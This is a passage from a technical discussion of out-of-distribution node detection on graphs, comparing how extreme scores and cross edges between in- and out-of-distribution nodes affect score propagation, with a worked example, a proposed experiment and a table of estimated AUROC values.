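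Suppose an OOD author scores 3, co-authors average 2, and authors from the same conferences average 8. With $\alpha = 0.5$, one round of propagation gives 2.5 along the co-author route and 5.5 along the conference route. The average of the two is 4, so a detector with a threshold of 5 rejects the author, whereas it would have accepted the author using the conference route alone. But the method weights all routes equally, so a route with many cross edges can still cause a wrong decision. Yin and colleagues report better detection than existing methods on three datasets. Their propagation rule doesn't limit the energies, so it is also vulnerable to extreme scores.

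### An experiment to separate the two causes

A direct test would start from one trained network and its initial scores, then vary the extreme scores and the cross edges independently. To vary the extremes, researchers could stretch the highest and lowest scores without changing the order of the scores, so that AUROC before propagation stays the same. They should stretch correct and incorrect extremes separately, because correct ones do harm only at cross edges.

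Researchers could vary the number of cross edges by taking one edge between two ID nodes and one between two OOD nodes, then swapping their ends to create two cross edges. This keeps every node's degree the same. If they use the swapped edges only for propagation and not to recompute the logits, the classifier's own mixing cannot affect the comparison.

The table shows the simple model's rough estimates of AUROC, in per cent, after one round with four neighbours per node. In the last column, a random 1% of OOD nodes have scores so high that, after the round, they and all their neighbours score higher than every unaffected node.

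| Cross edges per node | No extreme scores | 1% of OOD nodes extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.1 | 81.0 |
| 1 | 78.3 | 75.4 |
| 2 | 69.9 | 68.4 |

Here, one cross edge per node harms detection more than the extreme scores do, and these scores matter less as cross edges increase. Real graphs could differ, especially if extreme scores cluster on hubs, so the placement of OOD nodes should be realistic too. One way to do this is with Um and colleagues' epidemic models, in which an OOD node spreads that status to its neighbours.

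None of the comparisons above varies both factors this way. Ma and colleagues come closest by propagating a bounded and an unbounded score over the same graphs. However, softmax confidence and energy also rank nodes differently before propagation, and the graphs differ from one another in much more than their cross edges.
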